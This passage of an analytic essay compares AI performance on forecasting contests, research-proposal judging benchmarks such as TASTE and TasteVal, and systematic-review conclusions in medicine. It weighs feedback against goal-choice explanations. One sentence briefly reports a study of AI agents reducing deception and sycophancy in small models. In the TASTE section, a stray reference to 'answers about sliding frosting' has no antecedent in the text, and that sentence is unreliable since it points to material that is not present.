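Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which differ mainly in the model they use. They search for news and then follow a prompt of about 30 lines, which requires the model to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. These bots make it possible to separate the model's contribution from the software's.

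When the software is the same, better models and longer reasoning both improve forecasting scores. In the spring contest, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question against the other simple bots when it reasoned at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the version that reasoned more won every time.

The software built around a model also affects forecasting scores, even when the model is the same. In autumn 2025, the five best elaborate bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving scores by about 0.9 points a month, so good software was equivalent to roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress. In November 2026, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* similarly put general models about six months behind specialised systems. The best simple bot came second of 96 in spring 2025 but only 18th of 173 a year later, as other developers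 got better at building this software.

It is harder to say which parts of the software help. Searching for current information clearly helps. The error of one system, AIA Forecaster, rose 3.6-fold in a live test when its developers removed its search tools. Averaging forecasts helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the latest contest scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best. Metaculus also surveyed bot makers in the spring and compared 33 features of their bots with the scores. After correcting for the number of features tested, it found no significant link between any of them and success. The survey covered only about 42 bots, though, so it could easily have missed a useful technique.

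### What a good forecast says about judgement

These scores seem hard to reconcile with the finding that many models barely distinguish reliable news sites from unreliable ones. One possible explanation is that a forecaster can do well without judging each source carefully. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest had the answer "no", so expecting little to change is a good starting point, and the simple bots are prompted to give extra weight to little changing. Averaging several runs also cancels some of the errors in individual runs.

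Another shortcut is to copy other forecasters. ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its organisers announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) that AI systems had probably caught up. On some of its questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the 527 entrants with enough settled market questions and found that 442 had done worse than they would have by repeating that price. None had clearly done better, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

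If both sides stay close to the market price, their scores will be close however well they reason. But this criticism applies equally to the superforecasters, whose median was one of the two entrants that came closest to beating the price. It also doesn't apply to the half of the benchmark's questions that come from statistical series, which have no market price to copy.

Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, also disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* describes superforecasters who hardly changed their forecasts about the US central bank when others reacted strongly to the news, and were right. A bot tied to market prices would have moved with the market. This is one example from an interested party, and the company says its comparisons are few. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus's finding that the Pros had led "by a large margin", which fairly describes the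 contests up to mid-2025 but not the two in 2026.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE*, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can judge research that nobody has carried out yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed disagreements and could change their scores. The time allowed works out to about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

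At first, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. The team therefore kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

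Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the labels 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both are among the best models at other work. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models were near chance and Astra was below it.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable wasn't just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. But both tests used the same pairs, so together they are weaker evidence than two tests on different pairs would be.

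Fable's mistakes also followed a pattern. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% are directly comparable, Fable was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a score that low suggests that Fable consistently judged these pairs by the wrong criterion.

Baig and colleagues found that the models were probably relying too heavily on the prompt. The instructions told both researchers and models not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered its prompt. But on the 18 pairs with a shared prompt, the models based 42% of their choices mainly on the prompt, compared with 5% on the other pairs. When the team removed the prompt, the models gained 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs, or about three pairs. The answers about sliding frosting were similar,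 in that they dealt with the question as asked and gave too little attention to what would help.

In recorded discussions, 17% of the experts' disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views about what makes research valuable. A model could be right about what will work and still lose marks for disagreeing with the label. So TASTE measures agreement with a small group of researchers, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would lead to better results.

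### Discounting weak trials in medicine

Medicine has a more developed procedure for judging a body of evidence, the systematic review, in which experts collect every study that bears on a question, assess how trustworthy each one is, and draw a conclusion. Suppose five small trials favour a painkiller, but the patients in them knew which treatment they were getting. One large trial, in which patients did not know, finds no benefit. A reviewer may reasonably trust the large trial over the five small ones.

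Polzak and Lozano (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies that experts had used and checked whether the models reached the experts' conclusions. The models had between 7 billion and 700 billion weights. All of them lacked scepticism towards weak findings, and their answers were overconfident. Larger models were not consistently better, and reasoning before answering did not necessarily help.

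Extra training on medical knowledge made the models less accurate, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem. Their performance also tended to fall as the text got longer, which suggests that some of the errors may come from difficulty with long documents rather than from giving weak trials too much weight. Both problems can lead to the same final answer, so a fair test of scepticism would keep the length constant and change only the quality of the trials. The study dates from May 2025, and its models are much weaker than those that tied with the Pros in 2026, so the results may not hold for current systems.

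### Clear feedback as an explanation

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The results so far fit this description. Every question in a forecasting contest eventually has a known answer, but no later event shows which of two unused proposals was better. Forecasting and judging research also differ in many other ways, so comparisons within research are more informative.

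Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) made one such comparison, in the same field as TASTE, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This shows that models can do useful safety research when they can measure progress, but not that they can reliably predict which idea will work, because anyone with a reliable measure can try many ideas and keep the best.

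A benchmark called TasteVal limits that strategy by restricting computing time. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. Sherburn compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per problem. The comparison uses the amount of computing a researcher needs to reach a given score:

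$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the expert needs}}{\text{computing the model needs}}$$

The best model on TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it reached the experts' level with less than half the computing. With only eight problems, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. Even at the low end, the model would be ahead of the experts, whereas on TASTE no model came near them. Unlike a model judging a proposal on TASTE, which learns nothing until it has finished, a model working on TasteVal learns from each experiment before it chooses the next.

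A forecasting bot can't test its answer either, because the event hasn't happened yet. But its developers can learn from past questions. The forecasting company Mantic trained an open model further on questions with known outcomes, and the model's score on a set of past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8. Metaculus has also shown that a simple formula fitted to earlier results can correct bots' probabilities, although the gain was small. Researchers could not easily correct the overconfidence in the medical study this way, because they would need the true answers to many questions that the trials leave open.

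### Rival explanations

Forecasting systems may do better than systems that judge research simply because they get search tools and repeated runs. In autumn 2025, the most successful forecasting bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with about 7 times for the unsuccessful ones. On TASTE, a single model wrote at most a few thousand tokens about a pair of proposals. Fable's improvement with effort suggests that giving research judges the same tools and repeated runs could close part of the gap. Researchers could test this without new labels.

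Another possibility is that models are good at pursuing a goal somebody has set but bad at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Models are given the question in forecasting contests and TasteVal, as they were with the famous mathematical problems they solved in 2026. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The feedback explanation doesn't obviously predict this, because no experiment or proof checker can verify that a model has designed a good study of politics.

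The medical results favour the feedback explanation instead, because a systematic review starts from a fixed question and the models still drew the wrong conclusions. This evidence is weak, but only because the models are old. If current models match the reviewers, the distinction between pursuing a goal and choosing one will look more important than the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks.

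Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, complicate both explanations. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions researchers took but fell far short on concrete approaches. So a model may be able to identify roughly which subjects are worth studying but be poor at proposing how to study them, which is nearly the opposite of what Hall and Myers found. The measure is harsh, though, because a model that proposed something better than anything researchers did would score lower for it.

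Conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the open problems for AI forecasters, could help to separate these explanations. One example is estimating how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The forecaster is given the question, as in an ordinary forecast, but only one party wins, so nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. If bots are much worse at estimating such effects than at ordinary forecasts, poor feedback is a likelier cause than difficulty in choosing a question.

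For research proposals, the direct test would be to carry out both proposals in a pair and see which gives more useful results. The human proposals behind TASTE allowed for four months of work and up to $15,000 of computing a month. Testing 20 pairs on that scale could cost $2.4 million in computing, excluding pay.
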